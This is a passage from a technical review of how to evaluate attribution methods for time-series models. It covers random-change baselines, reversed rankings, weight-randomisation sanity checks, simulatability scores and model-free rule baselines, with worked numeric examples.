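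Some models have other inputs, such as a text prompt, which could account for the variation. Altering the whole series while leaving the prompt alone separates the series' effect from the prompt's. *Lotus* (2026) does this for a language model that classifies sensor signals, by shuffling the signal, replacing it with noise or setting it to zero. On 8,222 recordings of human activity, accuracy fell from 58.4% to between 26.5% and 32.2%, close to the 28.3% that a model would get by always choosing the most common class. On 930 sleep recordings, it fell from 70.5% to 45.2% under all three alterations, close to the 45.3% from always choosing the most common class. The model therefore uses the signal, although this check can't show which points it uses.

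A tester should compare individual outputs as well as accuracies. Suppose a weak classifier labels 100 heartbeat recordings, ten of which are abnormal. It detects five of the abnormal ones and wrongly labels five normal ones "abnormal", so its accuracy is 0.90. When the tester sets every recording to zero, the classifier labels them all "normal", and its accuracy is again 0.90. The classifier looks constant if the tester compares only accuracies, but ten of its 100 labels have changed.

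A forecaster's error can also stay the same when its forecast changes. If the true value is 10 and an alteration moves the forecast from 8 to 12, the error is 2 both times. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) measures how much a forecaster's error grows when it loses an additional input, such as a related series. According to the paper, an increase near zero means the input had little net benefit, but does not prove that the model ignored it. *Abstain Mask Retain Core* (2025) reports that masking the earliest time steps often reduced forecast error. In those cases, the models were responding to the masked steps, but the steps made their forecasts worse.

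This caution applies to a recent result about models that seem to ignore one input channel. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) gave forecasters a second series, a time-shifted copy of the target that revealed the target's future values. On random walks, whose steps can't be predicted from the past, the forecaster Chronos-2 could have copied the answer, but its relative error improved only from 1.02 to 0.98. The paper suggests that the models effectively ignore the second series. This is plausible, but measuring how much the forecasts change when that series changes would test it more directly. If the forecasts don't change at all, a correct attribution gives the whole channel a score of zero, and a change test restricted to that channel must end in a tie.

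### Redundant evidence

Removing only part of the redundant evidence in an input leaves the model's output unchanged. Suppose an ECG of 1,000 points contains ten equally abnormal beats, each with a ten-point QRS spike, and the model outputs the highest abnormality score of any beat. Altering the top 5% of points, ranked by a correct attribution, removes at most five spikes. The remaining spikes are enough to maintain the output, so it falls in neither the attribution arm nor the random arm. Altering the top 10% removes all ten spikes, and the output drops. Altering a random 10% would change only about one point in each spike, which may well leave several spikes recognisable.

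Redundancy can also make an attribution method's scores misleading. Occlusion covers one beat at a time, and in this example covering a single beat doesn't change the model's output, so every beat scores zero. SHAP averages over many combinations of missing beats and divides the credit equally among the ten. An all-zero attribution from Occlusion therefore doesn't show that a model is constant.

### Models that ignore order

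A classifier that uses only the average of a series depends on every value but not on the order. The "swap" change, which reorders the values in a short interval, has no effect on it in either arm, but zero replacement does. With zero replacement, an attribution can beat the random change on some models that ignore order. If the output is the series' highest value, for example, zeroing that point matters far more than zeroing any other. A tie under "swap" and a clear success under zero replacement therefore suggest that the model uses values and ignores local order.

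To check this, the tester should shuffle each series into its own random order and run the same trained model. Applying one fixed permutation to every series is a different test, because the value from point 40, for example, always moves to the same new place. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines the UCR archive, the standard collection of time-series classification datasets. It cites a finding that a fixed permutation barely changes accuracy on about a third of 112 datasets, and concludes that classifiers can solve those tasks from the values at fixed positions.

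*Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark* (2025) uses permuted datasets to test two classifiers. If a classifier's accuracy is unchanged, the paper infers that it did not rely on order in the original data. This inference is safe only if both accuracies come from the same trained classifier, because a classifier retrained on permuted series may reach the same accuracy using different evidence.

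Forecasting has a longer history of such tests. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022) shuffled the inputs of three Transformer forecasters and a simple linear model. These are the average changes in their squared error:

| Dataset | Linear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | +27% | −0.1% | +0.1% | +2% |
| ETTh1 (electricity transformer) | +81% | +73% | +57% | −0.1% |

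(The paper's detailed results show that its two averages for Informer are swapped.) FEDformer ignored order on exchange rates but relied heavily on it on ETTh1, so its design doesn't always make it ignore order. Ignoring order also made its exchange-rate forecasts worse. Repeating the last value is a good forecast for exchange rates, but a model that ignores order can't identify which value came last. At the shortest forecast length, repeating the last value gave an error of 0.081, while FEDformer's error was 0.161 on the original input and 0.160 after shuffling.

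Later designs addressed the criticism. Shuffling the input of the Transformer in *tsGT* (2024) raised one of its error scores from 0.057 to 0.283.

### Does the language model in a forecaster matter?

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, studied three forecasters that pass a time series through a language model trained on text, and used shuffling to investigate that component. They also trained three simpler versions of each forecaster, with the language model removed, replaced by a single attention layer, or replaced by a single Transformer block. Across 13 datasets and two error measures, the simpler versions beat the original in 26 of 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

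They then shuffled the input and recorded how much the error grew:

| Dataset | Forecaster | Original | No language model | Attention layer | Transformer block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Time-LLM | 51.8% | 56.0% | 53.8% | 50.3% |
| ETTh1 | OneFitsAll | 62.1% | 58.6% | 68.5% | 58.0% |
| ETTh1 | CALF | 50.5% | 56.2% | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| Illness | Time-LLM | 99.0% | 76.5% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
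| Illness | OneFitsAll | 86.2% | 68.9% | 108.3% | 90.8% |
| Illness | CALF | 113.0% | 118.0% | 87.3% | 102.6% |

The table shows that all of these forecasters depend on input order. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which reports "no appreciable change in performance" after shuffling, and *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), which repeats that shuffling barely changes the predictions. On ETTh1, shuffling increases the error by nearly as much with the language model as without it. Masking the input had a similar effect on that dataset, increasing Time-LLM's error by 32.5% with the language model and 39.5% without it.

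The comparison works like a random-change baseline. The increase was 56.0% without any language model, so the 51.8% increase with one does not show that the language model has learned to follow the order of a time series. The Illness results are less clear. Time-LLM was more sensitive to both shuffling and masking than all three of its simpler versions, but the Illness dataset has only 966 weekly time steps, and the results have no error bars.

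Because Tan and colleagues trained the simpler versions, their experiment shows that a forecaster can learn to use order equally well without the language model. It doesn't show that the language model contributes nothing in the original forecaster, since the remaining layers may have learned to do what the language model did there.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability*. They compared three copies of the language model GPT-2, one with weights learned from text, one with weights learned from time series, and one with weights set to pass data through almost unchanged. They froze these weights and trained only small input and output layers on small datasets. All three copies did about equally well, so the small layers can adapt to almost anything placed between them.

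Zhang and colleagues then trained the small layers on about 100 million samples and tested the forecasters on new datasets without further training. On ETTh1, the error was 0.476 with the text-trained weights, 0.802 with the pass-through weights, and 0.417 for a model trained entirely on time series. The language model therefore helped, but less than training on time series did.

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, are more positive. They trained forecasters on over 8 billion observations and compared the full versions with versions whose language model had random weights or was missing. The full version was best in 71% of the tests and helped most when the data changed character over time. On NASDAQ data, for instance, removing the language model raised the squared error from 0.735 to 1.854 in one design, but on an electricity dataset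 it lowered the error from 0.353 to 0.328.

They also let the forecaster choose whether each segment of a series goes through the language model or bypasses it. In one design, the language model processed 14% of segments in the electricity consumption data and 84% in the air quality data, so how much a model uses a component can depend on the data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed because the studies followed different protocols. It recommends comparisons that hold the data, tuning and random seeds fixed and report paired uncertainty intervals.

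### Models that respond for one class only

A model can also respond to alterations for one class and barely respond for another. The average over all series then conceals the difference. With two equally common classes, the results in the running example could have come from the following accuracies:

| | Original | Random change | Explanation-guided change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
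| Class B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The whole gap of 0.28 comes from class A, and the test provides no evidence about the attributions for class B. The gap also depends on how common the classes are. With the same model and attributions, the gap would be 0.056 if class A made up 10% of the test set and 0.504 if it made up 90%.

Baer and colleagues looked for such differences in their first 2025 paper. They trained ResNet and InceptionTime networks on FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices, and tested five attribution methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and Occlusion). They drew 300 test series per class from each dataset and altered 2% of the points at a time until half had changed, recording the probabilities after each step. They then computed the degradation score, which is positive if altering the most important points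 first does more damage.

The clearest example was FordB with InceptionTime and Occlusion. Scores for class 0 stayed close to zero under all six main replacements, which included zero, noise and flipped signs. Scores for class 1 varied widely and were much higher on average.

Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks associate certain replacement values with one class. If zero is associated with class 0, setting points to zero can flip the prediction for a class 1 series but only reinforces the prediction for a class 0 series.

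This may also explain why six attribution methods each flipped about 1,745 of FordA's training predictions in the 2023 comparison. Class 1 makes up 48.7% of that training set, or about 1,754 series, so nearly every class 1 series may have flipped and no class 0 series. The effect did not occur on FordB, where zeroing stretches of the series flipped up to 95% of the predictions in the same comparison. That could not have happened if predictions for one of its two nearly equal classes had never flipped.

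An unresponsive class is not necessarily a defect. A classifier might reasonably label a heartbeat "normal" unless it finds an unusually wide QRS spike. Removing parts of a normal beat then doesn't change the label, because the label depends on the absence of such a spike. To test attributions for the normal class, the tester would need a replacement that introduces abnormal features. Baer and colleagues likewise recommend trying replacements that push predictions towards different classes. They tried nine constants between −2 and 2, but on FordA and FordB none raised the weaker class's score above 0.04.

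### The class-adjusted score

Baer and colleagues propose a score that penalises differences between classes. For two classes with mean degradation scores $\overline{DS}_0$ and $\overline{DS}_1$, it is

$$DS_c = \overline{DS} - \alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\overline{DS}_1 - \overline{DS}_0\right|$$

where $\overline{DS}$ is the mean over all series and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. They use $\alpha = 1$. If the classes are equally large, $\overline{DS}$ is the midpoint between the two class scores, and the penalty is half the distance between them. Subtracting half the distance from the midpoint gives the lower of the two:

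$$DS_c = \frac{\overline{DS}_0 + \overline{DS}_1}{2} - \frac{\left|\overline{DS}_1 - \overline{DS}_0\right|}{2} = \min(\overline{DS}_0, \overline{DS}_1)$$

Since the study used 300 series per class, readers can recover both class scores from the published averages. The lower one is $DS_c$, and the higher one is $2\,\overline{DS} - DS_c$. These are some of the results for InceptionTime:

| Dataset | Attribution | Replacement | Mean | Lower class | Higher class |
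|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Occlusion | Zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordA | Gradients | Zero | −0.096 | −0.197 | 0.005 |
| FordB | Occlusion | Noise | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.338 |
| Wafer | Occlusion | Zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |
| Wafer | Occlusion | Noise | −0.204 | −0.419 | 0.011 |

On FordA, Occlusion's respectable average of 0.205 combines a strong result for one class with no measurable result for the other. The poor average for plain gradients also comes from a single class, for which the ranking appears to be reversed. On Wafer, the results for zero and noise conflict more sharply than the averages did, at 0.540 and −0.419, and in both tests one class contributes little.

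The adjusted score equals the lower class's score only when the classes are equally large. Wafer's full test set is 10.8% class 0 and 89.2% class 1. If class 0 scored 0.54 and class 1 scored zero, the mean over all series would be 0.058 and the penalty 0.27, so the adjusted score would be −0.21, although neither class has a negative score. Sampling the classes equally, as the study did, avoids this problem.

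With more than two classes, the penalty is half the average difference over all pairs, which can make an unresponsive class hard to spot. Suppose six of seven classes score 0.40 and one scores zero. The mean is 0.34 and the penalty is only 0.06, so the adjusted score is 0.29. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may understate the differences on ElectricDevices, which has seven classes.

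The penalty also treats every difference between classes as a fault, but an attribution method may be better for one class than for another. Baer and colleagues later studied artificial data and found differences between classes even when they scored attributions against the known features.

Reporting results separately for each class avoids these difficulties, and each class should have its own random-change baseline. A degradation score near zero can arise in two ways. If neither the attribution-guided change nor the random change affects a class, the test cannot assess the attributions for that class. If both changes do equal and substantial damage, the model is responding to its inputs, but the attribution has done no better than chance for that class.

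## Two other references: the reversed ranking and the network with random weights

Some testers reverse an attribution's ranking and alter the lowest-scored points first, which shows whether the order of importance matters. Testers can also give the model random weights and repeat the whole analysis, which shows whether a finding depends on what the model learned. The random-change baseline instead shows whether the top-scored points matter more than an arbitrary selection. An attribution can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

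### The reversed ranking and the degradation score

Suppose a classifier labels a heartbeat correctly with a probability of 0.90. A tester replaces its points a quarter at a time, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up:

| Share altered | Most important first | Least important first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
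| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The two columns meet at the end because both series then consist entirely of replacement values. The degradation score is the average gap. Baer and colleagues write it, for $m$ steps, as

$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(PC_{\text{LeRF},i} - PC_{\text{MoRF},i}\right)$$

where $PC$ is the predicted probability, MoRF stands for "most relevant first" and LeRF for "least relevant first". Here the score is 1.30/4, or 0.325. It can range from −1 to 1, and the same attribution with its order turned around would get −0.325.

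A uniformly random ranking has an expected score of zero, because any ranking is as likely as its reversal and the two have opposite scores. Zero on this scale is therefore the null reference.

The score comes from work on images. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) introduced it because a neural network can react strongly to subtle changes, so the squares that disrupt its output fastest don't necessarily contain meaningful information. Altering the least important squares first tests whether the remaining squares are sufficient for the classification.

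*Perturbation Effect* (Šimić, Sabol and Veas, 2022) introduced tests of time-series attributions that also change the low-scored points. It presented evidence that the most common metric, which uses only the most-important-first curve, is misleading on time series. The extended version (Šimić and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments in which a class probability dropped from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whichever points they altered. The attribution would have looked excellent on the most-important-first curve alone, but the least-important-first curve fell just as fast, which suggested that the replacement value caused the drop.

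They also give other reasons. The usual curve can look plausible even for random scores, and it doesn't show when a method has ranked the points backwards. An average over many series can hide a method that works well on only some of them.

Their version of the score gives more weight to the early steps, where the points with the most extreme scores change:

$$DDS = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - M_i)\left(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\right)^3$$

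$L_i$ and $M_i$ are the probabilities on the two curves, starting with the unaltered series at $i = 1$. Dividing by the largest possible value keeps the result between −1 and 1. The heartbeat above has a weighted score of 0.423. An attribution with gaps of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.00 would have the same unweighted score of 0.325, but a weighted score of 0.255, because its advantage comes later.

A companion measure, the Perturbation Effect Size, is the share of series with a positive weighted score minus the share with a negative one. Suppose 25 of 100 series score 0.95 and the other 75 score −0.05. The mean score is positive, at 0.20, but the effect size is −0.50 because the ranking is slightly backwards on most of the series.

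### Can it replace random points?

A weighted score near zero is not enough to show that an attribution method should be avoided, although Šimić and colleagues argue that it is and that the score therefore removes the need for a random comparison. By their own account, a replacement value that ruins every prediction also produces a score near zero, however good the attribution. The tester has to look at the two curves to tell whether the attribution or the replacement caused the low score. If both curves collapse at the first step, the replacement is the more likely cause.

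A positive score can also mislead, because a comparison with the reversed ranking rewards a method for identifying the points that don't matter. Suppose a method correctly gives its lowest scores to the flat stretch after the T wave but orders everything else almost arbitrarily. Zeroing its ten top-scored points might lower accuracy from 0.94 to 0.86, while zeroing ten random points lowers it to 0.88 and zeroing the ten lowest-scored points leaves it at 0.94. The gap to the reversed ranking is 0.08, but the gap to random points is only 0.02. The smaller gap is more informative about which points the model relies on.

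Reversal can also make the problem of unequal edits worse. In the earlier example of a standardised series, zeroing ten peaks was an edit of length 6.3, about twice as long as zeroing ten random points. If the attribution scores points by their distance from zero, the reversed ranking starts with the points closest to zero. In a series of 100 points whose values follow a bell curve, zeroing the ten closest is an edit of length 0.23, so the explanation-guided edit is 27 times as long as the reversed one. If the model reacts to any large edit, this attribution would get a high degradation score.

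A negative score doesn't prove that the ranking is backwards, either. Occlusion's score on Wafer, for example, was positive with zeros and negative with noise, so reversing the attribution because of the noise result would have made it worse with zeros.

### One reversal instead of many random rankings

The main attraction of the reversed ranking is its cost. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose it as a general substitute for random explanations. Their starting point is that a raw quality score is hard to interpret by itself, because the same score may be outstanding for one input and average for another. The Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is the quality $q$ of an explanation $e$ minus the quality of its reversal:

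$$QGE = q(e) - q(e^{\text{inv}})$$

To reverse the ranking, the tester gives the highest score to the feature that had the lowest, the second-highest score to the feature that had the second-lowest, and so on. For example, scores of 0.1, −0.1, 9.0 and 4.0 become 4.0, 9.0, −0.1 and 0.1. The set of values stays the same, so the method also works with quality measures that use the scores themselves, not just their order. Comparing an explanation with its reversal takes two evaluations, the same number as comparing it with a single random explanation.

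For their main test, Eiras-Franco and colleagues trained a small neural network on Avila, a dataset with only ten features per example, so that they could try all $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible rankings. Their quality measure keeps the top-ranked features, sets the others to zero and averages the model's output for the class over every number of features kept. Keeping the top features is the same as removing the least important ones first, so with this measure the QGE is the degradation score.

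They then checked how well the QGE preserved the order of the original quality scores, using Kendall's rank correlation (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order). Averaged over five inputs, 85% of pairs kept their order, for a correlation of 0.70 ± 0.12. The alternative of subtracting the average quality of random rankings needed more than six of them to do as well. On Glass, a dataset with nine features, the correlation was 0.74, and matching it also took more than six random rankings. Under Spearman's rank correlation, the QGE's advantage was smaller and lasted only up to four random rankings on Avila and five on Glass.

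Reversal has less of an advantage over random rankings than it appears to. Subtracting the same number from every quality score leaves their order unchanged, so random rankings can change the order only if a new set is drawn for each attribution. A tester who compares several attributions of the same heartbeat can use one set of random rankings for all of them. This preserves the original order and, with enough rankings, also provides a null distribution. Reversal does save computation when the tester has thousands of different series, since each series needs its own random rankings.

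It is also unclear how much of the saving carries over to time series, because the experiments used tables, images and text. On ImageNet photographs, reversal improved Kendall's correlation by 0.11 to 0.15 over a single random ranking when the test altered squares of 32 by 32 pixels, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 when it altered single pixels. A long series altered one point at a time may be closer to the second case. Reversal also gained less than 0.01 with a quality measure known to vary widely from run to run.

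The more basic limit is that a reversed ranking gives only one comparison, with the opposite extreme. If the explanation-guided accuracy is 0.60 and the reversed accuracy is 0.94, the tester knows that the order matters but not how often a random choice of points would bring accuracy down to 0.60. Only repeated random draws can show that, so the reversed ranking can't give a p-value for the attribution. With many series, the tester can run a paired test on their degradation scores, but the test shows only whether the attributions do better than their reversals on average.

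### Giving the model random weights

Eiras-Franco and colleagues also repeated their test on an untrained network. The quality of different rankings varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 0.191, but reversal still preserved the order better than a single random ranking. Some inputs affect an untrained network's output more than others do, so a correct attribution can still beat both random points and its own reversal. To find out whether a result depends on training, the tester has to change the weights.

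In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this a standard check for image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputed the attribution after each step. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. If the attribution hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. They also trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its attributions with those of a network trained on the true labels.

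Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backprop, which works like Saliency but discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps barely changed even when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues noted that the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible in its maps after several blocks of layers had become random, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled almost as soon as the randomization began.

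None of this involves altering the input, and the results can contradict the change test. On a ResNet-50, *Restricting the Flow* gives these degradation scores for squares of 8 by 8 pixels:

| Attribution | Degradation score | Adebayo and colleagues' weight test |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | not tested |
| Gradients | 0.002 | pass |
| Guided Backprop | 0.491 | fail |

Both results for Guided Backprop can be right. Its maps mark edges, and a trained classifier needs edges, so altering those edges damages its predictions. But the maps would mark mostly the same edges for an untrained network, so they reveal little about what training added.

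Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found the same conflict and blamed the weight test for part of it. Pure noise passes the test easily because two noisy maps never resemble each other, which favours gradients because they are noisy. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the input, the layers above them can't either, so a correct attribution gives that part a score of zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking attribution methods.

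The result of the weight test also depends on the data. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained and a random network may both rightly produce a map of the digit. They built tasks in which only part of the picture determined the label. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended on the espresso. Guided Backprop marked the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the weight test necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Given the digit example, passing the test is necessary only where the trained and random networks depend on different parts of the input.

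Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, applied the weight test to time-series networks, alongside a change test and four other measures. They found that all six measures were independent and that none of their nine attribution methods was consistently best. So on time series too, a method that does well on the change test may do poorly on the weight test.

### The dead salmon

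*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, later revised) turns the comparison with random weights into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The analysis found "active" spots in the salmon's brain because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that methods for explaining AI can similarly find plausible explanations in networks that have learned nothing.

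To build the null distribution, a tester makes many null models by destroying the learned computation under study while keeping the network's architecture. For example, the tester can randomise all the weights or only some blocks of layers. The tester then runs the entire explanation method on each null model, computes the same measure of fit as for the trained network, and counts how many null models do at least as well. The p-value formula is the same as for random changes.

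The paper's first experiment uses BERT, a language model, and sentences from IMDb film reviews labelled as positive or negative. For each layer, a simple classifier called a probe learned to predict the label from the layer's activations, averaged over the sentence. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, which would usually count as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But probes trained on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT did well enough that no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the copies. A random network probably still gives different words different activations, and a probe can learn from these which words are favourable. The later layers of the trained model did show a growing advantage over the copies, so the result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

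A trained network can also beat its random copies on this test. When probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The null models kept the learned word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Because the embeddings stayed fixed, this comparison shows what the later layers add. Testing the whole network would have required randomising the embeddings too.

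These experiments test probes, not attributions, so applying the method to attributions needs care. For attributions, the paper suggests measuring how well the scores correlate with the effects of changing the input. An attribution method that predicts those effects perfectly on any network has a correlation of 1 on the trained network and on all 100 random copies, so $p = (1 + 100)/101 = 1$. It fails the test even though all its attributions are correct. Using the raw drop in the model's output instead could let a poor method pass. An untrained network may hardly respond to its input, as on Avila, so the trained network could show a larger drop simply because it is more sensitive.

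A version closer to the change test would keep the trained model and randomise only the source of the attribution. For each of 99 copies with random weights, the tester computes attributions, zeroes the ten highest-scoring points in each series, and runs the trained model on the modified series. If the trained model's own attributions lower its accuracy to 0.60 and those from the copies lower it only to between 0.70 and 0.76, then $p = 0.01$, and the difference depends on the learned weights. If the copies' attributions also lower it to 0.60, the advantage over random points, which leave accuracy at 0.88, does not depend on what the model learned. A rule that doesn't use the model at all might do equally well. The attribution could still be correct, as with the handwritten digits, if the trained model relies on the same points that score highest in an untrained one.

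| Reference | What is randomised | What is held fixed | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-change baseline | Which points the tester alters | Trained model, data, number of points, kind of replacement | The top-scored points matter more than random ones | The test found no advantage over chance; the model or the replacement may be the reason |
| Reversed ranking | Nothing; the order is turned around | Trained model, data, set of scores, kind of replacement | High-scored points matter more than low-scored ones | The order makes no difference, or is backwards for this replacement |
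| Random-weights network | The model's weights | Architecture, data, explanation method | The finding depends on what the model learned | Architecture and data could account for the finding; the attribution may still be correct |

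## What beating random shows about the information an explanation carries

An attribution that beats the random-change baseline has marked points that matter more to the model than arbitrary points do. Someone with no access to the model can sometimes find the same points by looking at the input, so beating the baseline does not show that the attribution carries information about the model.

### A definition of carrying information

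An explanation carries information about a model if it helps an observer predict how the model will respond to changes in the input more accurately than they could from the input alone. For a heartbeat classifier, the observer sees a recording, the class the model gave it and several altered copies, and predicts the class the model will give each copy. They do this first without the attribution and then with it.

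Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this comparison into a score, the normalized simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the observer is correct on 70% of the copies without the attribution and 82% with it, it gains 12 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 0.40. A negative score means the explanation misled the observer. Mayne and colleagues applied the score to 18 language models that explained their own answers in words. Other language models served as observers, and the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.365. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) makes the same comparison, with and without the explanation, for attributions put into words.

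The gain depends on the observer. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), training models to explain their behaviour produced explanations that helped weak observers but hurt strong ones, because the explanations were confident and often wrong. A weak observer may also benefit from an explanation that only points out something visible in the input. To control for this, Mayne and colleagues compared models' own explanations with those written by other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped observers more, even when the other models were stronger.

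Information theory gives a definition that doesn't depend on the observer's skill. If $F$ is the model, $A$ the attribution and $X$ the input, the conditional mutual information $I(F; A \mid X)$ measures how much the attribution reduces uncertainty about the model for someone who already knows the input. Suppose a hospital is equally likely to use either of two classifiers, one that relies on the QRS spike and one that relies on the T wave. An attribution that always marks the part the classifier uses identifies the classifier, so it carries one bit, while an attribution that would look the same for both carries none.

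### A rule that ignores the model

A rule that marks the ten highest points of every heartbeat can be applied with only the recording. If the hospital uses the QRS classifier, zeroing the marked points might lower accuracy from 0.94 to 0.60, while zeroing ten random points lowers it to 0.88. With 99 random draws, $p$ is 0.01, so the rule passes the test. But it would have marked the same points if the hospital had used the T-wave classifier, so $I(F; A \mid X) = 0$.

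The fall to 0.60 is evidence that this classifier depends on the peaks, but the tester got it by running the classifier on altered recordings. Before the test, nobody could have worked out from the marks which classifier the hospital uses.

A fairer random change does not solve the problem. Random blocks match how the marks are grouped, and a size-matched control removes the advantage tall points have when the tester sets them to zero, but the rule could still beat both if the classifier uses the spike.

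The remedy is to run the same test on rules that ignore the model and use them as further baselines. Such rules could select the highest points, the steepest points or the middle of the series. Suppose accuracy is 0.88 after changing random points, 0.62 after changing the highest points and 0.60 after changing the points the attribution ranks as most important. The attribution then beats random selection by 0.28 but beats the highest-points rule by only 0.02.

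An attribution that ties with such a rule may still be informative, since a correct attribution for a classifier that relies on peaks has to mark the peaks. The tester can learn more by looking at the series where the rule and the attribution mark different points, or by applying the attribution method to a second model, such as a network with random weights, and seeing whether the marks move. The tester should also choose the rules in advance. Someone who tries fifty rules and keeps the most damaging one has used the model's responses to select it, so that rule is no longer model-free.

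### Experiments with model-free rules

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) compared 16 attribution methods with four model-free references. These were random scores, two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), and the image itself with its negative values removed, which is close to a rule that marks peaks. They scored each method on how well it located T- and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. When the background was smooth and correlated, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method in two of the four tasks. They advise caution about one of these two tasks because its shapes stood out unusually clearly.

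In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested 14 evaluation metrics by applying them to nine attribution methods and three dummy methods that ignore the model: a random map, a Sobel filter and a fixed blob in the centre of the picture. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, classified by two networks, and 2,000 small CIFAR-10 images, classified by one.

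Six of the metrics measure faithfulness by altering pixels and recording the model's response. Stassin and colleagues expected these to rank the dummies last, but none of the six ranked all three dummies badly for every network and dataset. Pixel Flipping and Selectivity, which work much like the change test, ranked the random map well on ResNet-50. Another of the six ranked the central blob best or worst depending on the dataset. A metric based on randomising the network's weights correctly ranked the edge filter and the blob badly, but it ranked the random map well, as such tests usually do with noise.

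The team concludes that the faithfulness metrics are unreliable, which is fair for the random map but less so for the other two dummies. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so altering the centre may well damage a prediction more than altering the pixels that a poor attribution marks. A metric that ranks the blob well could therefore be measuring damage correctly, even though the blob carries no information about the network.

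### When a tie hides information

Failing to beat random also doesn't show that an explanation carries no information. For example, a correct attribution with its ranking reversed fails the test but keeps all its information.

Redundancy is a more common cause. *TempShap* (2026) tested attribution methods on artificial data with eight features. Two were equally noisy copies of the signal behind the target, and the other six were pure noise. A method that removed one feature at a time credited the two copies with only about half of their combined contribution, because the remaining copy made up for the missing one. Neighbouring time points often have nearly the same value, so they can stand in for each other in the same way.

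The change test can end in a tie even when the attribution is right, as with the earlier ECG, where any one of ten abnormal beats was enough to maintain the output. Given the attribution, an observer can still predict that altering all ten beats will lower the output and that altering the flat stretches won't, so the attribution carries information despite the tie.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) point out the same ambiguity in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. If accuracy stays the same after the marked features are removed, the method may have marked the wrong ones, or removing the right ones may not have been enough to cause a mistake. They built 70 artificial datasets, each with 50 features over 50 time steps, in which they knew where the signal was. They replaced masked values with new draws from the process that generated the data, so the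 altered series stayed realistic.

For LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, the accuracy curves for the attribution methods were no different from the curve for random scores. Yet these networks classified more than 95% of the series correctly, so they must have used something in the input. A steep fall in accuracy was also an unreliable sign of success, because the methods with the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision (the share of marked features that contained signal) and recall (the share of signal features that the method marked).

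### Remove and retrain

The best-known attempt to measure information more directly is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, developed for images. They wanted to be sure that a fall in accuracy came from lost information and not from the strangeness of the altered pictures. The procedure has four steps:

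1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels of each image, from 10% to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.

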